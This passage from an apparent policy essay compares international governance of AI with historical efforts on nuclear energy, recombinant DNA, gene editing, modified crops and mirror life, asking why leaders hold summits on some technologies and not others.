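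Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the APEC summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", he said (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". This was a change from September, although on the same trip he also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

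The agreement is known only from officials' comments. None of the written statements released after the talks mentioned it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's version, but it is a request and does not mention weapons. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared just after the summit. At the end of the month, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

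Much depends on how "major" is defined and on what a human must do to be "involved". An officer who has four seconds to approve a target, for example, is involved in the decision only in a limited sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands.

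A rule about military strikes would also have had no effect on the agents in the July incidents, which belonged to companies and were taking tests. The incident channel and the exchange on testing would have been more relevant, but Bessent's reported remarks after the meeting left both of Wu's questions open. If the incidents did push AI up the two leaders' agenda, the results by late November mostly addressed a different danger.

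Neither side visibly gave anything up. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad, and Beijing objected. When Bessent announced the agreement in an interview, he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that American laboratories had to stay ahead. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two presidents held hands and hugged briefly. They were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and Reuters listed tariffs as the unfinished business for that meeting.

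## Nuclear energy

People looking for a precedent for AI usually turn to nuclear energy. Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?* describes how the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI mentioned nuclear war, and how Sam Altman and others called for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and sends inspectors to check that they do not divert it to weapons.

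The history is also a good test of the four explanations, because hopes for nuclear energy and fear of it rose and fell at different times. Leaders met to discuss it in 1945 and again between 2010 and 2016. In 1955, when hopes for atomic power were near their height, governments sent scientists instead of leaders.

### Three leaders in Washington

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. On 15 November President Truman read reporters a declaration he had signed with the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King. They wrote that only their three countries had the knowledge essential to using atomic energy.

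In the text, published by the Truman Library (1945), the leaders described the bomb as a means of destruction "hitherto unknown". They saw no adequate military defence against it and did not expect any country to keep a monopoly. They said they had met to consider how to prevent destructive uses of atomic energy and promote peaceful ones.

These two aims were hard to separate because making a bomb depends largely on the same methods as industrial use. The leaders therefore offered to share basic science with any country that would do the same, but would share industrial details with other members of the United Nations only once there were "effective enforceable safeguards" against military use. Carnegie Endowment's *Nonproliferation Turns 60* (2005) concludes that only political bargains, not secrecy, could keep civilian and military uses apart.

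Fear was clearly the leaders' main motive. They asked for a UN commission with four tasks, three of which concerned control, disarmament and inspection. But the conditions also suited the three governments, which would keep a valuable lead until someone devised the safeguards.

The meeting was much smaller than an AI summit, and the main rival, the Soviet Union, was not there. The Soviet Union joined the effort in December, when its foreign minister and his American and British counterparts proposed the commission together. The UN General Assembly created the commission on 24 January 1946, less than six months after the bombing of Hiroshima.

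### Why inspection was not enough

The American government then had to work out what to propose. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, gave the job to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company. They wrote what is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

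Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, started by looking for a system of inspection that would work. After more than seven weeks they agreed unanimously that inspection could not provide security by itself if countries were free to run their own nuclear industries. They had several reasons:

- Peaceful and military production are nearly identical for much of the process, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do.
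- One plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments.
- Few good scientists would want a job that consisted of policing other scientists. Without them the inspectors would fall behind and might not recognise a new kind of factory when they saw one.
- Each country would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat.

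The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would carry out all the dangerous activities, including uranium mining and plutonium production. Countries and companies could do the rest. Inspectors would no longer need to establish what a uranium mine was for, because a government that opened its own would already have broken the rules. Other countries would then have an early warning.

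The plan relied on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and that rich deposits are found in relatively few places. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with the help of uranium. The consultants acknowledged that control would be "vastly more difficult" if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

Barnard and colleagues thought that safeguards on atomic energy could succeed only if they were built around its benefits, partly because an agency that also developed power and medicine would attract able staff. In 2023 British ministers made the reverse argument, that dealing with AI's dangers would help the public accept it.

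The consultants' hopes were also fairly modest. They quoted a panel of scientists, including Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, who expected atomic power to supplement coal and oil. The panel saw no scientific basis for atomic cars or aircraft, and thought atomic energy would probably be more valuable as a research tool than as a source of power.

The Americans' willingness to give something up is better evidence of their concern than anything they said. Acheson's committee estimated that explaining the plan to other governments could save a capable rival as much as a year on a five-year bomb programme, but recommended the plan anyway. It did not say when the United States should stop making bombs, and the timing soon became one of the main disputes.

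### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen as his representative, presented the American proposal to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the idea of an international authority and added punishments for countries that broke the rules. Under the plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch argued that a country might have a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the authority's plants, which left little time for debate.

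The United States offered to stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the whole system was working. The Soviet Union would not surrender its veto and objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. It abstained when the commission voted at the end of December, and the plan was a dead letter by early 1947, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. (Backovsky and Bryson write that the Soviet Union vetoed the plan, but an abstention was enough to kill a scheme that could not work without it.)

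A better negotiator might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Americans, who were sending their soldiers home while Soviet troops stayed in eastern Europe, were unwilling to give up their bombs without adequate controls. Both governments had good reason to fear the weapon, but each also feared being without it. Concern about risk can explain why governments meet, even if they do not go on to agree.

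### Atoms for Peace

By December 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons too, and President Eisenhower proposed a much smaller deal to the UN General Assembly. In *Atoms for Peace*, he spoke of the "dark background of the atomic bomb" and promised to help solve "the fearful atomic dilemma" (Eisenhower, 1953). Countries that produced nuclear material would give some of it to a new international agency, which would guard it and use it for medicine, farming and electricity in the world's "power-starved areas" (quoted in Milestone Documents, *Atoms for Peace Speech*).

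Eisenhower's proposal did not require any country to give up its bombs, factories or veto. This made it far easier to accept than Baruch's, but also far less protective. Eisenhower also cared about how the United States looked. He told the General Assembly that the United States wanted to show its desire for peace and not merely its strength, a sensible message for countries that had not yet taken sides in the Cold War.

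In December 1954 the UN General Assembly adopted a single resolution that expressed hope for the prompt creation of an atomic energy agency and decided to hold an international technical conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

### Geneva, 1955

The conference met in Geneva from 8 to 20 August 1955, according to a United Nations committee report, though the IAEA's *The Geneva Conference* gives the closing date as 25 August. The IAEA account lists 1,428 participants and 1,067 papers from 38 governments. The conference was the largest meeting the UN had yet convened.

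More countries attended than submitted papers. I. I. Rabi, the American physicist who did much of the early planning, recalled that the UN invited 84 countries and over 70 sent delegations. In *International Cooperation in Science*, Rabi (1956) estimated that there were about 1,400 official delegates and roughly as many observers, who could not join the discussions. A photo caption published by NS Energy gives 25,000 participants, which is far too high for the conference itself and may include people who came to see the exhibition. The Americans had built a working reactor in Geneva, and about 60,000 people saw it in two weeks.

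The idea had been unpopular at first. When Rabi visited European scientists in 1954, many expected a propaganda stunt, a Soviet boycott, and papers that secrecy would make uninteresting. Their mood changed once the conference was certain to happen, and American scientists soon submitted more than 1,000 papers. Time's *The Atomic Future* (1955) described the delegates as optimists "caught up in the dream of a peaceful atomic revolution".

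Poorer countries had particular reason to hope for benefits from atomic power. At the UN that October, a delegate from Soviet Byelorussia pointed out that underdeveloped countries had two-thirds of the world's people but only about 7% of its electric power capacity. He argued that atomic power could play a decisive part in their progress and that industrial countries should help them build it. His speech, recorded in the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the Seven Hundred and Sixty-Third Meeting* (1955), is an early version of the argument governments now make for building AI capacity in poorer countries. He also used the speech to repeat the Soviet demand for a ban on nuclear weapons.

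Enthusiasm for nuclear energy was high in 1955, and governments responded with a scientific conference and an exhibition. The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had met in Geneva weeks earlier, but mainly to discuss Germany, European security and disarmament. The conference's nearest equivalent in AI is probably AI for Good, not the Bletchley summit.

Leaders were nevertheless interested in atomic power. Eisenhower strongly supported the conference, and the Soviet premier sent its president a telegram. But the organisers wanted to keep politics out, so their rules excluded political discussion and a committee of 20 scientists checked the papers for propaganda. Inviting national leaders would have defeated that purpose. Enthusiasm for atomic power helped put it on governments' agendas but did not produce a leaders' summit.

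Walter Whitman, the conference's secretary-general, admitted in *Assessment of the First Conference* that "the enthusiasts" had overestimated how soon nuclear power would be economical. By the second conference, in September 1958, several smaller countries had reduced or postponed their plans for power stations, according to an American government account held by ICAAD, a human rights group. Yet attendance had nearly doubled to 2,692. Attendance is therefore a poor measure of enthusiasm, because it can keep growing after expectations have started to fall.

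Rabi was worried as well as hopeful. Every nuclear power station produces material that could be used in bombs, and he thought little time was left to create an international control agency. He also expected most countries to build reactors for prestige and security, even where they made no economic sense. Their apparent enthusiasm for cheap electricity might partly be interest in a future weapon.

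### The bargain that survived

Governments approved the IAEA's statute in October 1956, and it came into force the following July. Under the statute, a country can ask the agency for materials, equipment or advice. In return, it promises not to use the help for any military purpose and lets inspectors examine the project. This was a reduced form of the 1945 bargain, because the agency could inspect only the projects it supported and any others that countries chose to put under its supervision, and countries with nuclear weapons kept them.

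The table shows how the terms changed.

| Plan | What other countries would gain | What they would have to accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' declaration, 1945 | Basic science at once, industrial methods later | Enforceable safeguards before they received industrial details | UN commission |
| Acheson–Lilienthal report, 1946 | Power and research developed with an international authority | No uranium mines or plutonium plants of their own | Basis of the Baruch Plan |
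| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The same, and an eventual end to American bombs | The same, and punishment without a veto | Failed by early 1947 |
| Atoms for Peace, 1953 | Nuclear material for medicine, farming and electricity | Peaceful use of what they received | Plan for an agency |
| IAEA, 1957 | Materials, equipment and advice | Inspection of the projects they had help with | Still at work |

Governments agreed to create the International Atomic Energy Agency only after they stopped asking each other to give up very much. Even then, it had an uncertain start. An American report in the National Security Archive on the agency's first General Conference, in 1957, describes growing scepticism about the immediate prospects of atomic energy. It was also unclear what the agency would do that countries could not arrange between themselves, since the nuclear powers often supplied reactors directly to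 friendly countries.

The weakness Rabi had described became obvious in 1974, when India tested a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. By then the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had extended inspections to all nuclear material in member states without nuclear weapons, but India had not joined.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

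More than half a century after Truman's declaration, Barack Obama also made nuclear danger the subject of a leaders' meeting. In a speech in Prague in April 2009, he called a terrorist with a nuclear weapon the most immediate and extreme threat to global security. He set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years and promised a summit within one year.

Making highly enriched uranium is very difficult, but a group that stole a few dozen kilograms might be able to build a crude bomb. Civilian research reactors in many countries still used it as fuel. Much of this uranium had come from the United States or the Soviet Union under programmes that followed Atoms for Peace, so the summits were partly dealing with a risk that the earlier bargain had helped create.

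Forty-seven countries attended the first summit, in Washington in April 2010, and nearly 40 sent their head of state or government. Just over 50 attended each of the next three, in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. The guests included China, as well as India, Pakistan and Israel, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States did not invite Iran or North Korea. The guest list is mostly consistent with concern about risk as the motive, since it included countries that held dangerous material, whether or not they belonged to the treaty.

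The leaders issued joint statements that were not legally binding and brought national pledges, which diplomats called "house gifts". A country might promise to give up its highly enriched uranium, convert a reactor to safer fuel or tighten its laws, and then report on its progress at the next summit. Groups of countries made joint promises known as "gift baskets". In 2014, for example, 35 countries promised to put the IAEA's security guidelines into practice at home.

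The voluntary pledges at the nuclear security summits worked better than one might expect. Ukraine promised in 2010 to remove all its highly enriched uranium by the next summit, and did so. About a dozen countries gave up the last of theirs while Obama was in office. Officials felt pressure to finish because they had a fixed date and other leaders were watching, and others could check the result because the uranium had left the country. The AI companies' safety commitments in Seoul also had a deadline, but the companies themselves judged whether they had kept them.

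The pledges made at the summits largely excluded military stocks, which make up more than four-fifths of the world's weapons-usable material. Some of the countries that gave up uranium might have done so without a summit, and may have delayed the announcement until one was held.

Enthusiasm for nuclear technology does not explain the nuclear summits. Some governments hoped for a revival of nuclear power in 2010, but the Fukushima accident in March 2011 damaged those hopes, and Germany decided to close its reactors. Yet more countries attended the Seoul summit a year later than had attended the one in Washington. Hosts also had less to sell, because there was little money to make from old reactor fuel. This may be one reason the nuclear summits kept to their subject while the AI summits moved towards investment.

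When leaders met in 2010 to discuss nuclear terrorism, nobody had set off a stolen nuclear bomb. Because they were trying to prevent something that had not yet happened, their meeting is a closer parallel to the 2023 Bletchley summit than the response to Hiroshima is. But the danger was easier to imagine in 2010 than in 2023, because governments already knew what a nuclear explosion does to a city, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had shown that terrorists were willing to kill thousands of people.

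The host also mattered, as the series began with Obama and ended in 2016, his last full year in office. He had not intended it to be permanent, and at the last summit the leaders handed the remaining work to existing bodies, including the UN, the IAEA and Interpol. Russia, whose relations with the West had collapsed after it annexed Crimea, did not attend. The danger remained, and the IAEA still holds ministerial conferences on it. Concern about theft explains the subject of the summits, but Obama's interest seems to explain why national leaders met to discuss it and why they stopped doing so.

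### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In 1945 leaders could point to two destroyed cities, but the warnings before the Bletchley summit were about AI systems that nobody had built yet, so a government could credibly doubt the danger. Even after Hiroshima, and with detailed plans, governments took 12 years to create a fairly weak nuclear agency. That record suggests that warnings alone should have produced even less for AI. They did produce a summit within months, though a summit is much easier to arrange than an agency with inspectors.

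Nuclear technology and AI also differ in who owns them. Governments paid for the bomb, owned the plants and decided which secrets to release, so Truman, Attlee and King could offer to share the technology. Sunak, by contrast, had to ask AI companies for access to their models. An agreement between governments on AI would also need companies to cooperate, or laws requiring them to.

Finally, inspectors can weigh uranium. Barnard and colleagues designed their system around this scarce material, which shows where a nuclear programme is. An AI model is a file, and once a company has released it for download, nobody can collect all the copies. In that respect AI is more like clay and iron, the common materials that worried Barnard and colleagues.

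Advanced chips are probably AI's closest equivalent to uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that chips may even be easier to control. Each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. Training a frontier model also takes a large, visible data centre. The paper proposes an international agency that would share the benefits of AI and check that countries regulate frontier training. Only countries that passed the check could import the best chips.

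This proposal applies the nuclear bargain to chips instead of reactors, and it depends on powerful models continuing to need enormous numbers of chips. By the proposal's own account, its case would be much weaker if better methods let developers use less computing power or spread the work across many sites. The consultants of 1946 had a stronger case because they could be confident that uranium would stay essential for a decade or two. Chip controls would also do little about models that people can already download.

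Backovsky and Bryson, who favour a body modelled on the IAEA, respond to several other objections. Critics say that nuclear governance began with failure and improved mainly after crises, and that American efforts to contain the technology did more than international cooperation. They also say that the routes to disaster are clearer for nuclear technology than for AI, and that AI spreads more easily. Backovsky and Bryson accept most of the history but consider the technical differences less important than they seem, since computing needs physical equipment and energy. The main lesson they draw is from the IAEA's design as an institution, which combines technical skill with enough independence to contradict a powerful member. It did so in 2003, when its director general told the Security Council that inspectors had found no nuclear weapons in Iraq.

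Their argument is persuasive about what a good agency would look like, but less so about how governments would agree on one. The IAEA took decades to build its reputation, and Backovsky and Bryson themselves say the world cannot wait 12 years for an AI equivalent.

Others hope that a meeting about benefits could lead to cooperation on safety. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), written after the Paris summit, suggests the Geneva conference of 1955 as a model, because expert talks on civilian uses drew attention to safety and led to a forum for nuclear governance during the Cold War. This is less convincing given that the General Assembly had called for the International Atomic Energy Agency in the same resolution as the conference, eight months before the scientists met. The conference did not give governments the idea, though it may have made it easier for the two Cold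 War sides to work together afterwards.

The nuclear powers of the 1950s also had something that other countries wanted, and they could require inspections in return. The United States has a similar advantage in AI today, but through Pax Silica it is asking its partners to cooperate on supply chains rather than accept inspectors.

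## Genetic engineering

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. A bacterium that takes up this DNA copies it whenever it divides and may use it to make a protein, such as human insulin.

When biologists learned to engineer genes in the early 1970s, they expected great things of the technique, and some feared that they might start an epidemic. Hope and fear grew together, as they later did with AI. But scientists, not presidents or prime ministers, called the main meetings on genetic engineering.

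### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes Pollack as later calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg postponed that part of the experiment.

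Two years later, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire heard that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had joined two pieces of DNA, each of which made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic. "Now we can combine any DNA," someone in the audience called. Those still there on the last morning voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, and the academy turned to Berg.

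Berg and ten colleagues replied with a letter to the journal Science in July 1974. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, made four recommendations:

- Scientists everywhere should put off two types of experiment until they understood the hazards better. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself.
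- They should think carefully before putting any other animal DNA into bacteria.
- The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, should set up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines.
- Scientists from all over the world should meet early in 1975.

The signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. (Time's *DOOMSDAY* found a precedent in 1939, when physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.)

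The AI pause letter of 2023 had no such effect. Berg's group had asked for much less. Its pause covered only two types of experiment, and a conference was due to reconsider it within months. Boyer and Cohen, who had as much to lose as anyone, also signed Berg's letter.

### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 people met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Roughly 90 of the scientists invited were American and 60 came from 12 other countries, including the Soviet Union. Berg chose the final list. Fredrickson writes that nobody came to represent an organisation, whereas Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025) mentions people from companies and government agencies. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the conference ended. The American government paid most of the bill through the NIH but did not run the conference.

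The organisers wanted to discuss only whether the experiments were safe. Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and then ruled that subject out of the discussion. One of the conference's working groups had asked for an international treaty against military use, but the organisers left the request out of the final statement.

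They also left out the ethics of altering plants, animals and people. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) explains that this was deliberate, partly because time was short and partly because such uses were still speculative. The narrow agenda probably made it easier to reach an agreement in three and a half days.

It also left a large gap, because scientists could restrain themselves but not a government. A Soviet delegate told the closing session that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. By then, according to Cobb, the Soviet government had started a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA.

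Governments had dealt with biological weapons separately. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them, came into force a month after Asilomar. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, count 188 member states but note that the treaty has no system for checking that they comply. Scientists wrote the rules for laboratories and diplomats wrote those for states, so who made the rules seems to have depended more on whose behaviour had to change than on how frightening the danger was.

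The organisers proposed that laboratories match their precautions to the risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four grades of precaution.

| Risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions, added to those above |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazards accurately and expect them to be slight | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
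| Low | The result is a new kind of organism, but probably no more dangerous or harder to treat | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, access for staff only, safety cabinets for work that produces fine droplets |
| Moderate | The result could well cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, bacteria that grow poorly outside it |
| High | The damage could be severe | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria that cannot spread outside |

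Scientists were to put off experiments that were too dangerous for any existing laboratory, including work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes and with genes for toxins. For all other experiments, the most important precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

Only four or five people voted against the statement on the last day, among them Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the 1974 letter. The evening before, lawyers had told the participants that they might face lawsuits and government regulation, and Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to agree. They were afraid of other people writing the rules as well as of disease.

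### Rules attached to the money

The day after the conference, a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for all federally funded laboratories. The NIH's full guidelines, issued in July 1976, graded laboratories from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (the precautions for the deadliest known microbes). They also graded the bacteria from EK1 to EK3. An EK2 strain had to be one in which no more than one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory, and for EK3 scientists had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

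The NIH funded the vast majority of American recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its money from anyone who ignored the guidelines. Companies without NIH grants followed them voluntarily, as Imperiale and Casadevall note, and official bodies in other countries issued their own guidelines.

The best explanation of why governments did not need a summit on genetic engineering is that a public funder could control most of the work through its own grants, without a treaty or the kind of inspection that nuclear negotiators had argued about. In 2023, by contrast, private companies funded frontier AI, so ministers could not control it by threatening to withhold grants.

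This explanation is incomplete, because leaders could still have met to make the rules the same everywhere. Two other things probably made a meeting less likely. The technique had scientific promise, but it had not yet produced anything to sell, so there was no commercial boom. The fear also passed fairly quickly. Research soon suggested that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous, and the NIH relaxed the rules substantially from the end of 1978. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that millions of experiments had caused no documented harm to public health.

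For a few years, though, the fear was strong enough that politicians responded. Opponents went to court to stop the research, towns held public meetings, and members of Congress drafted bills, none of which became law. Politicians treated recombinant DNA as a domestic problem even though a new disease would have spread across borders.

Most of the people who tell this story as a success took part in it. Berg organised the conference, and Fredrickson became director of the NIH and oversaw the guidelines. Critics had little say at Asilomar. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter asking for public participation, but the conference never formally discussed it. Cobb also points out that most molecular biologists took no part in the debate, so scientists generally may have been less alarmed than the fame of Asilomar suggests.

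### The genome editing summits

In the 2010s biologists developed CRISPR, which made changing DNA at a chosen point much cheaper and easier. Doctors could use it to treat a sick person's cells. They could also use it on an embryo, and the person who grew from that embryo might pass the change on to children and grandchildren.

Scientists again acted first. According to *Trust in Science*, they proceeded much as they had in the 1970s, talking informally, publishing an appeal to hold back from certain uses, and then calling a larger conference. Some of the same people were involved, including Baltimore, who chaired the committee that organised the first International Summit on Human Gene Editing, in Washington in December 2015.

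Scientific academies organised these summits, which were not meetings of national leaders despite the name. The American, British and Chinese academies ran the one in Washington, and later ones followed in Hong Kong in November 2018 and London in March 2023. The organisers in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to create a pregnancy from an edited embryo until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed that doing so was right.

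Just before the Hong Kong meeting, news broke that He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, had gone ahead and edited embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. He defended the work on stage to a mostly appalled audience. The organisers called it irresponsible, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019.

The news was a focusing event even in Birkland's narrow sense, yet no government called other leaders together.

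One reason is probably that each country could deal with the danger at home. An edited gene does not spread like a virus, and embryos have to pass through fertility clinics, which governments can license and inspect. Many countries already banned the practice. China made it a crime in 2021, and since 2015 the US Congress has barred the country's drug regulator from considering trials. Patients can travel to a country with weaker rules, but national laws are still much more useful here than against an escaped microbe.

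Leaders could also leave the problem to the World Health Organization, which set up an expert committee within weeks of He Jiankui's 2018 announcement of gene-edited babies. The committee published its recommendations in 2021. A summit would have had little to settle about the case itself, because almost nobody defended his experiment.

The wider question of whether such editing could ever be right would have been hard to settle quickly. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, had already argued that a conference like his could not resolve disputes over altering inherited genes. The participants at Asilomar disagreed about facts and all wanted the research to continue, whereas people who disagree for religious or ethical reasons have little incentive to compromise. A politician who hosted a meeting on embryos could also expect to offend many voters and attract no investment.

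The London meeting's organisers concluded that this kind of editing was unacceptable for the time being. Eight months later, the AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park, this time with prime ministers among the guests.

### Modified crops and the Cartagena Protocol

Governments negotiated with each other about genetic engineering once companies began to sell its products abroad. A research funder in Washington could not stop a farmer in another country from planting modified maize, and a country that wanted to refuse the seed needed advance notice of shipments.

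More than 100 heads of state or government attended the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, where countries began to sign the Convention on Biological Diversity. In one clause, they agreed to consider a protocol on the safe handling of modified organisms. Leaders therefore helped start the process, but this was a small part of a meeting about the environment.

Officials and ministers negotiated the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety. Talks in Cartagena, Colombia, broke down in 1999, largely because a group of grain exporters including the United States, Canada and Argentina feared it would hurt their trade. Governments agreed on the protocol in Montreal in January 2000, and it came into force in September 2003.

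Under the protocol, a country must receive notice before the first shipment of a living modified organism, such as seed, that is meant for release into its environment. It then assesses the risks and may refuse the shipment, even if the scientific evidence is uncertain. Looser rules apply to modified grain for food, animal feed or processing. The United States, a leading exporter of modified crops, has never joined.

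The protocol is legally binding, unlike any of the AI summit declarations. Governments can evidently take a technology seriously without a leaders' summit, and may get further by leaving the details to officials. Modified crops had a large market and vocal opponents, but the dispute was over which countries could refuse seeds from others, a question that trade and environment negotiators already knew how to handle.

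### Mirror life

Mirror life is a harder test because the feared harm is far greater and the commercial interest much smaller. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Living things use one form of each, with left-handed proteins and right-handed DNA. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, but nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would consist entirely of them.

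In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in Science that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria, and published a 299-page technical report to support the warning. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. The scientists wrote that they could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", including humans, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

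The danger is uncertain because no mirror bacterium exists to study. Such a bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government science advisers have also pointed out that the reversed molecules that would hide it from the immune system might make it worse at infecting cells.

Several of the scientists had once hoped to create mirror organisms but changed their minds after studying the risks. The authors also had no product to sell. Both facts make it difficult to dismiss the warning as advertising, as some critics dismissed warnings from AI companies.

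Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains. But a company can make the molecules without making an organism. Spending on the organism itself seems to have been small. Particle News' *scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning* mentions two related American public grants from 2019, worth nearly $4 million together, which is a tiny fraction of the money going into AI.

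### What scientists and governments had done by late 2026

Scientists followed much the same course as Berg. They set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organised discussions, and held meetings at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and in Manchester in 2025, and at the National University of Singapore in September 2026. At the fund's request, the US National Academies also held a workshop, which they describe in *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). According to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist, the scientists who wrote the warning believed that nobody was still trying to make a mirror bacterium.

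They have not agreed on how much other research to restrict. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that cells use to build proteins. It could make useful mirror molecules in quantity, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which work to stop and which only to monitor.

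Governments did much less. At the end of July 2026, Parker, Crawford and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, found in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had "not yet articulated policy responses". But officials had begun to read about the subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* sets out options for oversight for members of Congress, and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued a warning in 2026.

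RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* reports that "mirror organisms" had appeared in US government documents and that the White House might be preparing restrictions on dangerous biological research. The article also links a ban to the September meeting between Trump and Xi, but leaves it unclear whether either side had planned to raise one.

Outside government, the proposals differ mainly in how soon they would involve states. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, as a step towards stronger government action. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wanted work on laws and treaties to start at the same time, because both take years. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire, they also recommended engaging China early, because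 an agreement only among allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

Kalra and colleagues have a strong argument for acting early, because there may be few warning signs before someone creates a living mirror bacterium, and the first one might already be impossible to contain. If leaders met whenever experts credibly warned of a catastrophe that crosses borders, they should have scheduled a meeting on mirror life by now. Nearly two years after the warning, no government had called a leaders' summit on it, whereas Sunak announced the Bletchley summit eight days after the statement on extinction risk from AI.

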